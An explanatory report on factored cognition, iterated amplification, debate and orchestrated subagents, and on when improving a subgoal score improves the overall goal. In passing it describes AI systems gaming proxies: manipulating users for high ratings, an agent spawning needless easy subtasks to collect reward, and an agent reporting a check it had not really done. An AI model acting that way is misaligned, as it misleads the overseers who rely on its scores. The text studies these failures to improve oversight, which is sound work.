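# Factored cognition and recursive amplification: does improving a subgoal improve the top-level goal?

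## How large tasks are split so that people can supervise them

Factored cognition means solving a complex task by splitting it into many small ones, each of which a person or a model can do quickly while knowing little about the rest. Iterated amplification uses this idea to train machine-learning models. A person solves a task piece by piece with the help of copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the combined result directly. Researchers at OpenAI and Ought, a non-profit research organisation, developed both ideas around 2018 to find a way for people to supervise AI systems on work too large or difficult for a person to judge. Both ideas assume that doing the parts better improves the overall result.

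### The supervision problem

A model in training needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks a program can compute it, as with the score in a game of Go. For others a person can supply it, either by doing the task (labelling an image, for instance) or by judging attempts at it. They call the remaining tasks "beyond human scale". One of their examples is managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well an AI system did it. Training could in principle wait for results, but evidence about the long-term health of a transit system, for example, takes about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow.

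In practice, developers fall back on a proxy, something they can measure that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The top-level goal is what the person who set the whole task wants. The difficulty is keeping that goal in the training signal when nobody can check the finished work against it.

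One way to supervise a large task is to divide it. Christiano and colleagues mention a hundred-page design document with the question "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?", and elsewhere they sketch how one might compare two designs for a public transit system. To combine these examples, suppose a city official has to assess a hundred-page transit design. The official can ask what might raise maintenance costs, which groups of riders the routes would serve badly, and where the system could run out of capacity. Each of these questions concerns fewer pages than the original. Anyone who finds a question still too large can divide it again, until the remaining questions are about isolated facts, such as the capacity of one interchange. Whoever asked about maintenance then combines several figures into an estimate, and the official combines the estimates into a judgement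 about risk.

Dividing the task into subtasks is called decomposition, the aim given to each part is a subgoal, and combining the results is recomposition. Nobody has to read all hundred pages, because a person can often see how a question divides without having seen everything it refers to. Recomposition also requires judgment. Somebody must decide how to weigh a cost today against a cost in twenty years, or which risks the city is willing to accept, and answering the subquestions does not settle either choice.

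The parts may also interact. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) divides the task of defending a collection of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how those attacks might combine. Without the third subtask, someone could analyse both kinds of attack flawlessly and still miss one that uses servers and routers together. According to OpenAI, the method requires that a person can identify clear smaller components of a task and do very small instances of it, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

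### Factored cognition and HCH

How much human thinking meets those requirements is an empirical question. In 2018, Ought defined factored cognition as the question of whether, and how, complex cognitive tasks can be divided into relatively small pieces that are each still meaningful. To study it, Ought designed "cognitive workspaces". A person in a workspace sees one question and can reply, make notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, so a tree of questions and answers grows under the original question. A budget limits the size of the tree, and each person might have only fifteen minutes.

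The workspaces are isolated from one another except for the incoming question and the answers to subquestions. This isolation makes people put their reasoning in writing. A person who spends a month on a problem builds up an understanding that nobody else can inspect, but people who work in a chain for fifteen minutes each have to write everything down, and a model can learn from what they write. The scheme would not work if people had to paste large objects into questions, so Ought let questions contain pointers. For example, a person can ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car and attach a reference to the novel.

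In principle such a tree can carry out any algorithm, because people in workspaces can follow the rules of a programming language step by step. So if factored cognition fails on a problem, it is because people working in short stretches cannot find the right procedure. Ought expected trouble with problems that people normally solve after learning concepts over a long period. An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is easy for a reader who has done the earlier exercises and very hard for someone who is new to the book and has fifteen minutes. Ought did not have a clear account of how a tree of such newcomers would solve it. Factored cognition also does not by itself produce an aligned AI system, meaning one whose work is directed at what its users intend. That requires a method for training a model on the tree's output.

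HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of such a tree. In HCH, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build this, but it gives a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help in thinking. A realisable version replaces perfect imitation with a predictor trained to predict what Hugh would say after consulting that same predictor, and it can be no more capable than the predictor. It is uncertain whether its answers would still reflect Hugh's judgement, even though every node in the tree imitates him.

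### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a training method intended to produce something like HCH. The overseer is the person or model whose judgement supplies the training signal. Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for a human overseer, $X$ for the model being trained, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team of $H$ and several copies of $X$. One round goes as follows.

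1. The overseer receives a question $Q$ and asks a subquestion $Q_1$. A copy of $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. The overseer reads it, asks the next subquestion, and after $k$ of them gives an answer $A$ to the original question.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from the record $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$ to imitate the overseer: which subquestions to ask, and how to combine what comes back. This saves the person's time.
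3. $H'$ and copies of $X$ answer many more questions in the same manner.
4. $X$ trains on the resulting pairs $(Q, A)$, without the subquestions, and so learns to give in one step the answer that the team reached in several.

The last step is distillation. The next round starts from the improved $X$, although in practice all four processes run in parallel.

At first $X$ answers at random, so the overseer works alone and can answer only the easiest questions. $X$ learns to copy those answers. With $X$'s help on easy questions, the overseer can answer slightly harder ones, which $X$ then learns to answer too. For the transit design, $X$ might first learn to find a figure on a page, later to estimate the maintenance bill from several such figures, and finally to answer the official's question directly. A tree that doubles with each level needs on the order of $2^n$ workspaces after $n$ levels.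 Ought hoped that $n$ rounds of amplification and distillation would approximate such a tree with only the compute needed to run one fast model. Each round uses a single step of decomposition rather than the full tree, and the trained model may reach its answers quite differently from the overseer.

Christiano and colleagues do not require the decomposition to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the team's answers are still worth learning from. But the answers must be better than a single copy's, and the loop has no external measure of "better". The overseer sets the standard implicitly by choosing subquestions and combining the answers, so a careless overseer would teach the model a careless standard. The 2018 experiments used toy problems and a hard-coded algorithm in place of the overseer, so they could not show whether people divide real tasks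 well enough.

### Dividing the evaluation

Two related proposals from 2018 leave the task undivided and help people judge the result. One is recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In reward modelling, a model learns from a person's feedback to predict how good an outcome is, and an agent then learns by reinforcement learning to produce outcomes the model rates highly. In the recursive version, the agent trained at one stage helps the person evaluate the agent at the next. For example, if an agent is learning to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person uses their help to judge the novel. The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, and Leike and colleagues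 describe it as a form of iterated amplification.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks as the only winner the one that said the most true and useful things. The full argument may be an enormous tree, but the debaters follow a single branch to a subclaim that the judge can check. If one debater misstates how many primes lie below some huge number, the other points to the half of the range where the count is wrong, then to half of that half, until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim is in doubt for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

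Splitting a task and splitting its evaluation can fail in different ways. In the transit example, people and models divide the work and the official combines their answers, so a wrong maintenance figure harms the final answer to the extent that the answer depends on it. In the novel example, one author writes the whole book and only the assessment is split. If the assessment leaves out some aspect of the novel, the reward doesn't cover it, and Leike and colleagues warn that training may then push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, an agent judged on plot, grammar and character could learn to copy other people's novels. Amplification carries both risks, because the recombined answer is both the team's work and the standard that the next model learns from.

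Researchers continue to study divided evaluation as a way for people to oversee AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model splits a judging task into subtasks, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a human rater, who also reviews the combined result. Over 3,957 questions, panels of three raters were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned raters to the two conditions at random, so the drop may have other causes. Still, an overseer most needs independent human judgement on these questions, and the small overall gain does not reveal the drop. Shi and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks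 can be usefully divided and how to divide them while preserving the purpose of the oversight.

### Orchestrators and subagents

In 2018 this was largely a plan for models that did not yet exist, but by 2026 commercial AI systems routinely divided their own tasks. In these systems, a model called the orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents, which are model instances that each carry out one part. Anthropic (2026) released a preview of "dynamic workflows" for its programming tool Claude Code in the last week of May, and the feature has since become generally available. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Claude writes a script that distributes a task over tens to hundreds of subagents, has other agents try to refute their findings, and combines the results. The programmer Jarred Sumner used it to translate Bun, a widely used program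 for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The job came to roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed.

Some of these systems closely resemble Ought's workspaces, with models in place of the human workers. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), every subagent works in isolation, shares no memory with its siblings and can create its own subagents. On a benchmark that requires collecting information from across very long documents, this design scored 81.36%, against 71.75% for a single coding agent built on the same model. But developers now divide tasks mainly because a long task exceeds what one model instance can process at once, or because parallel work is faster, and human supervision is at most a side benefit.

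Developers also train models to divide tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) singles out Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its orchestrator learned by reinforcement learning when to create subagents and can reportedly direct up to 100 of them. Training methods differ in which models are trained and what is rewarded. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes an earlier system, Conductor, whose orchestrator learns from whether the final answer is correct. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a single model to fill every position in the tree, and can reward each instance for success on its own subtask. On the hardest problems in a synthetic crafting game, their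 recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a similar single agent, after both had trained only on problems of medium difficulty.

So trained delegation can improve the whole. But in those cases somebody could check the final result, using a test suite for the translation of Bun and a target item for the crafting game. The tasks that led to factored cognition offer no such check. An overseer sees only subgoal scores, which measure how well each part is done, and has to infer from them how the whole is going. Gandhi and colleagues ran one variant that shows how this inference can go wrong. When they gave the model extra reward for the number of subtasks solved, it launched many easy and unnecessary ones, and its success rate on the actual task eventually collapsed. They could see the collapse because they were also measuring the top-level result. Where nobody can measure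 that result, supervision depends on whether improving one part of a divided task, by that part's own measure, also improves the whole.

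## What it means for a subgoal to contribute to the goal

Suppose a task has $n$ parts. Let $x_i$ be the work on part $i$, and let $G(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the top-level result, measured by what the person who set the task wants. Each part also has a subgoal score $s_i$, which an overseer can observe even when nobody can measure $G$. The context of part $i$, or $x_{-i}$ for short, is the work on all the other parts. Factored cognition and iterated amplification both rely on a claim about two versions of one part's work, $x_i$ and $x_i'$, in the same context:

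$$s_i(x_i', x_{-i}) > s_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; G(x_i', x_{-i}) \ge G(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Under the weak form of the claim, a change that raises the part's score does not lower the top-level result $G$, but may leave it unchanged. The strict form requires $G$ to rise. Either form can hold locally, in one context, or globally, in every context. Improving the parts separately is sure to produce progress only if the strict global form holds. The weak local form guarantees only that an improvement does no harm while the rest of the task stays the same.

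The contribution of a change is the difference it makes to $G$ with the other parts fixed, $G(x_i', x_{-i}) - G(x_i, x_{-i})$. Two small examples show how far this can differ from the change in the score.

Suppose every passenger on a transit line passes through two interchanges with capacities $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that the line carries $G = \min(x_1, x_2)$. Each interchange's score is its own capacity. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, raising $x_2$ to 6 leaves $G$ at 2, while raising $x_1$ to 3 raises $G$ to 3. The weak form holds globally here because extra capacity never reduces the minimum, but the strict form holds only for increases in the bottleneck's capacity.

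Now suppose two programs exchange files, and $x_i$ is the version of the file format that program $i$ uses. Each maintainer scores higher for a newer version, but the user only needs the versions to match, so $G = -(x_1 - x_2)^2$. If both programs use version 2, moving $x_1$ to 3 raises the first maintainer's score but lowers $G$ from 0 to $-1$. If the second program uses version 4 instead, the same move raises $G$ from $-4$ to $-1$. So even the weak form fails globally, and no one can tell from the first program alone whether the upgrade helps.

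### Factored utilities

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center studied this problem in the 1990s for systems of many learning agents, under the name "collective intelligence". Each agent learns to increase a private utility, which corresponds to $s_i$, and the designer wants their separate efforts to increase a world utility, which corresponds to $G$. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent $i$ and every two situations $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in what agent $i$ does,

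$$s_i(x') \ge s_i(x) \;\Leftrightarrow\; G(x') \ge G(x).$$

"Factored" has a different sense in "factored cognition", where it refers to dividing a task. A factored utility satisfies both the strict global form and its converse, so the utility also rises whenever $G$ does. A score that gives every piece of work the same mark satisfies the strict form trivially, because nothing ever raises it, but it is factored only if $G$ is also the same for all of those pieces of work.

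A more obvious requirement is that $G$ rises whenever everybody's score rises. This always holds when $G$ is the sum of the scores, but it gives very little protection against individual improvements that lower $G$. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example in which six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, and shorter travel times mean better scores. Each route consists of a narrow road, with a travel time of $10x$ when $x$ drivers use it, and a wide road, with a travel time of $50 + x$. With three drivers on each route, each trip takes 83 and the total is 498. Then a shortcut opens between the two narrow roads, with a travel time of $10 + x$. One driver who takes it cuts their time from 83 to 81, but the three drivers whose narrow road now has an extra car take 93 each, and the total rises to 524. One of those three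 can then cut their time to 92 by taking the shortcut too. Traffic settles with every trip taking 92, for a total of 552. Each switch improved the switching driver's own score but worsened the sum of the scores.

A theorem in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes all factored utilities. Simplified to a task in which each part acts once, it states that $s_i$ is factored exactly when

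$$s_i(x) = \Phi_i\big(x_{-i},\, G(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi_i$ increases with $G$. Once the context is fixed, then, a factored score is just $G$ on another scale. The reason is that two versions of a part that lead to the same $G$ must receive the same score, so no other feature of the work can count.

This condition is hard to meet for a score that depends on only one part. If $G = x_1 x_2$, raising $x_1$ helps when $x_2$ is positive and hurts when it is negative, so no score that depends only on $x_1$ can be factored in both contexts. Such a score is factored only if $G$ ranks the versions of that part in the same order regardless of the other parts. In Ought's workspaces, a person sees one question and little of the surrounding task. Anyone who judges an answer from inside the workspace is assuming either that this ranking stays constant or that the question includes enough of the context.

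### The difference reward

The simplest factored system gives every agent $G$ itself as its score. In a large system, however, an agent can hardly detect its own effect on $G$ among the effects of everyone else. Wolpert and his co-authors therefore proposed what later researchers call the difference reward:

$$D_i(x) = G(x_i, x_{-i}) - G(c_i, x_{-i}).$$

Here $c_i$ is a fixed default for agent $i$, such as doing nothing. Their own name for it was "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. To see why it is factored, change $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and keep everything else fixed. The default term does not contain $x_i$, so it cancels:

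$$D_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - D_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = G(x_i', x_{-i}) - G(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

$D_i$ therefore rises exactly when $G$ rises, and by the same amount, whatever the default. More generally, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari state in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that subtracting from $G$ any quantity that does not depend on agent $i$'s move leaves a factored utility.

The default does matter to anyone who reads $D_i$ as credit. In the example of the two interchanges, with capacities 2 and 5 and a default of 0, the line carries nobody if either interchange is removed. Each therefore receives a difference reward of 2, and the rewards add up to 4 although $G$ is only 2. The larger interchange gets full credit, even though enlarging it would not increase $G$. $D_i$ measures what the whole would lose without the part, while the contribution of an improvement is the change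 in $D_i$, which is zero when the larger interchange is enlarged.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on a version of the "bar problem", in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar every week, and a night is most valuable when six people come. When agents received an equal share of their night's value, they spread out evenly and overcrowded every night. In a typical run, the world reward $G$ in week 2,000 was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 when every agent received $G$, and 13.05, close to the maximum, with the difference reward. Agents that received $G$ took 6,500 weeks to find the optimum, more than thirty times as long as agents that received the difference reward. The optimum puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This scores very well on $G$ but is miserable for the 132, so the quality of a factored system's results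 is limited by the quality of its top-level goal.

Newer experiments also find an advantage for difference rewards. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), agents fight a simulated fire, and the program can replay any moment without one agent's action. The final burn score was 20.9% with difference rewards based on these replays, compared with 26.6% with a shared reward. In all eight pairs of runs, difference rewards also beat a local reward for suppressing nearby fire.

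Most divided tasks cannot be replayed. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that computing the default term requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Each difference reward needs two values of $G$, and the official with the hundred-page transit design cannot obtain even one. For such tasks, the difference reward defines what a subgoal score should track, but someone still has to find a score that does so.

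Even a perfectly factored system can get stuck. If both interchanges have capacity 2, enlarging only one does not raise $G$, so neither difference reward changes and neither agent has a reason to act, although enlarging both to 3 would raise $G$. A cruder score, each interchange's own capacity, would lead both agents to expand, which would solve the problem. A factored system guarantees that when every agent is doing its best given what the others do, no single agent can raise $G$ by changing its own action. Work on hierarchical reinforcement learning similarly distinguishes recursively optimal solutions, where each subtask is done as well as possible by its own measure, from hierarchically optimal ones, where the whole task is done as well as the decomposition allows.

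### When the other parts respond

So far the rest of the system has stood still. In practice an orchestrator reads a subagent's answer and changes its plan, and other agents adapt in turn. Let $r(x_i)$ be the work that the other parts do in response to $x_i$. Changing $x_i$ to $x_i'$ then changes $G$ by

$$\big[G(x_i', r(x_i)) - G(x_i, r(x_i))\big] + \big[G(x_i', r(x_i')) - G(x_i', r(x_i))\big].$$

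The first bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the effect of the response. Either can be positive or negative. When one program moves from version 2 of the file format to version 3, the direct effect is $-1$. If the other program also moves to version 3 in response, that adds 1, so the upgrade's total effect is zero.

The proof for the difference reward no longer holds, because the default term now depends on $x_i$ through the response. Suppose the default is version 0 and the second program overreacts by jumping from version 2 to version 5 when the first moves to version 3. Even though $G$ falls from 0 to $-4$, the first program's difference reward rises from 4 to 21, because version 0 would fit far worse with version 5 than it did with version 2.

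Wolpert and Tumer restore the guarantee by setting everything that agent $i$'s action influences, which they call its effect set, to a default. The subtracted term is then independent of the action, and there is no need to work out what the other agents would have done. In the file-format example, the effect set contains both programs, so the difference reward becomes $G$ minus a constant, which is the shared reward the method was meant to improve on. The more widely an action's effects spread, the less the difference reward gains over $G$. A rough guess at the effect set can still be useful. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations of data networks, the routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher with conventional shortest-path routing than with routers that learned from approximate difference rewards.

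Another option is to run the rest of the system without the part. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for two language-model agents, a "thinker" and a solver. It credits the thinker by comparing their joint result with what the solver achieves alone. The solver's lone attempt must not depend on the thinker's current output, which is the independence that the cancellation needs. But a system that has lost a part may behave unusually. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* examined a system in which several regional agents send their findings to a global agent that writes the report.

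*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) explains that deleting one agent's findings forces the global agent to write from an input it never receives in normal use, so the measured difference partly reflects how well the global agent handles missing findings. A shared reward worked better in that study. Anyone who measures contributions in a trained system therefore has to state what the other parts were doing at the time.

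In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) study systems in which components, such as language models and search tools, pass their outputs to later components. They call a component's score aligned if a higher-scoring output leads to an expected top-level result at least as good, once all the later components have run on it. To learn such scores, they sampled pairs of outputs, ran the rest of the system on each, and trained a model to prefer the output that led to the better result. Across five systems, the learned scores ranked 78% of pairs correctly. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was given twenty examples and ranked 49.5% correctly, no better than chance. A stronger judge might well do better today, but in this test a general impression of which output was better carried almost no information about which one led to the better top-level result.

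The learned scores also went out of date. After one component changed, the same output from an earlier component could lead to a different final result, so Wu, Sarthi and colleagues kept retraining the scores. The scores' alignment with the goal was local and had to be renewed as the other components changed. They also kept a change only if it raised the top-level result on a small validation set. This safeguard requires a way to measure $G$.

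### Four causes of failure

An everyday office task shows where the link between subgoal and goal can break. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. They divide the task into eight subgoals:

1. Find the contracts and the finance workbook.
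2. Establish the criteria, such as the budget target and notice periods.
3. List the active subscriptions and their renewal dates.
4. Collect usage data for each tool.
5. Convert the figures so that the tools are comparable.
6. Match spending against usage.
7. Investigate special cases.
8. Write the recommendation.

They then imagine four ways the work could go wrong and sort them by the capability the agent lacked, such as keeping track of facts or checking results. This report introduces a different classification, based on where the link between $s_i$ and $G$ breaks: the parts interact, the score doesn't accurately measure the subgoal, recomposition uses good parts incorrectly, or the decomposition leaves out something the goal needs.

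Interaction between parts is the cause when the agent cancels a cheap, rarely used tool. The cancellation closes the budget gap, so the budget subgoal succeeds, but a tool that the company is keeping depends on the cheap one for an integration and stops working properly. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the main tool costs 20 a year and brings in 50 if the integration works and nothing otherwise, while the cheap tool costs 2 and is useful only for the integration. The company's net benefit is then:

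| | Keep the main tool | Cancel the main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cheap tool | 28 | −2 |
| Cancel the cheap tool | −20 | 0 |

Cancelling the cheap tool always saves 2, so the budget score is the same in all three cases. The cancellation contributes $-48$ if the company keeps the main tool and $+2$ if it does not. If staff then rebuild the integration for 5, the net benefit recovers to 25 and the cancellation contributes $-3$.

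Ritchie and colleagues also found a failure of this kind in an actual run. A model planning a student's courses noted that every course had to be at second-year level and correctly ruled one out. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, it chose that same course. The repair succeeded and the timetable broke the rule. (They picked their cases from tasks that the model failed before extra training and passed after it, so the cases show what can happen and not how often.)

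When subanswers interact, correcting an error in one can even make the final answer worse. Suppose one subanswer in the transit review overstates track repairs by 10 million and another understates station repairs by 10 million. The errors cancel, so correcting only one of them makes the total wrong. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in systems of machine-learning models, where improving one model can make the result worse because its old errors had cancelled another model's.

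A score can also fail to measure its subgoal. In the subscription review, converting every price to a monthly cost scores well because it makes the tools comparable, but it hides an annual contract that renews automatically next week. The review was meant to catch that deadline. In a real run on a library catalogue, a model extracted 44 history books into a file and checked that the file was coherent, but it had not read the entire catalogue and never checked whether it had.

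Wu, Guo and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in a system for self-driving cars. They improved a model that estimates distances from pairs of images, lowering its error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the average precision of the car detector that used its estimates fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even after they retrained the detector. The error measure gave most weight to nearby objects, but most cars were far away.

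A small mistake in scoring a subgoal can do large damage to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a reward of $M$, and returns to the start. If $M$ is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, a full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Suppose the intermediate state is instead given a reward of 1 per step, a twentieth of the goal's value, to encourage the agent to move toward the goal. The agent now does best by staying in the intermediate state forever, because it collects 1 per step there and full circuits would earn only about 0.21. By the true measure it loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result. This happens because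 the new score rewards being in the intermediate state, when the subgoal was only to pass through it. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends is enough to cause this kind of failure, provided that the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

Sometimes every part is sound, but recomposition, the step that combines the results, misuses them. While collecting usage data, the subscription agent notices that most activity on one tool comes from service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. When it compares the tools, it includes only human logins, so a heavily used tool looks abandoned. Better usage data would not have helped, because the agent already had the correct data and left it out of the comparison.

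Pedestrian detection in *Fixes That Fail* had a similar problem. The improved distance model was more accurate within 20 metres, the range in which pedestrian detection was tested, but one detector's average precision fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, for whom the new estimates were probably noisier, and this seems to have impaired what it learned about nearby ones. When Wu, Guo and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distance model raised its average precision from 30.5 to 34.2.

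Finally, the decomposition may leave out something the goal needs. The subscription agent builds a consistent list of all the subscriptions in the finance workbook, but the workbook doesn't include those that some employees pay for on individual cards. None of the eight subgoals involves looking for them. In one of the real software tasks, a model rewrote a component and checked that its new functions were available, but didn't search for other code that still called the functions it had removed.

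Unlike the other causes, an omission can leave the weak form of the claim true for every part. For example, making the list of the workbook's subscriptions more accurate does no harm. But good parts do not guarantee a good whole, because $G$ also depends on a piece of work, $x_{n+1}$, that nobody is responsible for. If $G$ is the minimum over all the pieces, every subgoal score can reach its maximum while the missing piece keeps $G$ at zero, and the cause will not be visible in any subgoal score.

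## Doing a subtask well on its own terms and doing it well for the whole

When the parts of a task are done in sequence, each part creates the starting situation for the next. A part can therefore score well and still leave a poor starting point for the rest of the task. The clearest formal account of this comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a large task as a hierarchy of subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) introduces MAXQ, which writes the value of a whole task as a sum of terms that belong to particular subtasks. We can then see where a subtask's effect on later work appears in the sum, and whether the subtask's own score includes it.

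### Subtasks and the completion function

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in the world's current state $s$ and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the top-level goal is to maximize expected total reward. With MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks by hand. Each subtask has a termination condition, which marks the states where it ends, and a list of allowed actions, which can be single steps or further subtasks. It also has a pseudo-reward, a number for each terminal state that rates how good it is for the subtask to end there.

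The agent's score on a subtask is the real reward it collects during the subtask plus the pseudo-reward at the end. Pseudo-rewards do not count towards the total for the whole task, so the learning algorithm keeps two sets of estimates. It uses the set with pseudo-rewards to choose actions inside the subtask, and the set without them for the parent task.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. It has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and take them to one of the same four places. The reward is −1 for every action and 20 for a successful delivery. The whole task, Root, has two subtasks, Get and Put, and both use a third, Navigate, to drive to a marked place.

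Let $V(a,s)$ be the expected reward that the agent collects while it carries out $a$, an action or a subtask, from state $s$. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for finishing task $i$ once $a$ has ended. The value of choosing $a$ within task $i$ is the sum of the two:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

If $a$ is itself a subtask, $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, and so on down to a single action. Take a taxi one square south of its passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The first action is to drive north. This action is part of Navigate, which is part of Get, which is part of Root, so the value of the situation has four terms:

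| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $V(\text{North})$ | the move itself | −1 |
| $C(\text{Navigate}, \text{North})$ | nothing, since the taxi has arrived | 0 |
| $C(\text{Get}, \text{Navigate})$ | picking up the passenger | −1 |
| $C(\text{Root}, \text{Get})$ | seven moves, setting the passenger down, and the 20 for delivery | 12 |

The total is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$. Get on its own is worth $-2$. Its effect on the delivery is counted entirely in the 12, which belongs to Root. If one way of doing Get left the taxi in a worse place for the delivery, $C(\text{Root}, s, \text{Get})$ would fall, but $V(\text{Get}, s)$ would not reflect this.

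That cannot happen in the taxi example, because Get always ends with the passenger aboard at the same pick-up point, but it can happen when a subtask has more than one possible ending.

### The nearest door

Dietterich shows this with a maze of two rooms. A robot starts in the left room, the goal is in the right room, and two doors connect the rooms. Each move gives a reward of -1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and the subtask GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. The programmer gives both ways out a pseudo-reward of 0, which seems a fair way to express "leave the room", even though the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower.

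Put the robot 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper:

| | $V(\text{Exit})$ | $C(\text{Root}, \text{Exit})$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| Upper door | −4 | −2 | −6 |

Exit's score covers only the first column, so the robot learns to leave by the lower door and takes 8 moves when it could take 6. The second column has the missing information, but Root cannot use it because in the left room Root can only call Exit, and Exit chooses the door. In the terms of the previous section, switching to the lower door raises the subgoal score by 2 and contributes $-2$ to the whole.

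If the lower door is $d_L$ moves away and the upper door $d_U$, the upper door is better when

$$d_U + 2 < d_L + 6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d_U - d_L < 4.$$

So the robot should take the upper door whenever that door is less than four moves farther away than the other. Exit scores the upper door higher only when it is nearer, so it gives the wrong door the higher score when the upper door is one, two or three moves farther. When the doors are equally near, Exit scores them equally, although the route through the other door takes four more moves.

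The nearest-door policy is recursively optimal because it gets the highest possible score on each subtask, given the policies of any subtasks below it. It is not hierarchically optimal, because a policy that goes through the upper door fits the same hierarchy and gets more total reward. A hierarchically optimal policy can still be worse than the best possible policy, because the hierarchy may rule out the best behaviour.

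The loss in the maze is small because the subtasks at least move the robot forward. A careless termination condition can do much more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the subtask for the right room end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in that room a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make. In a larger maze of hallways, he had to specify that a robot leaving a hallway must arrive at a different intersection from the one it came from, because otherwise the best policy for the subtask was to take one step back.

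### Adding the later cost to the score

Setting the pseudo-reward to $-2$ for the upper door and $-6$ for the lower one fixes the maze. The upper door then scores $-4 - 2 = -6$ and the lower door $-2 - 6 = -8$, so the optimal policy for Exit takes the upper door. These pseudo-rewards are copied from the completion function. In general, if the programmer gives every terminal state its correct value, a recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

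To score this part of the task correctly, the programmer has to solve the rest of it. In the maze, that means counting squares from each door to the goal to get the values 2 and 6. If someone divided a task because nobody could solve it whole, the values of the exits are as hard to find as any other part of the solution.

Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 to find them by repeated correction. As Dietterich describes it, their method has four steps:

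1. Guess a value for each state in which a subtask can end.
2. Find the best policy for each subtask under those guesses.
3. Keep these policies fixed and find the best policy for the task above.
4. Work out from this solution what each ending is really worth, replace the guesses, and return to step 2.

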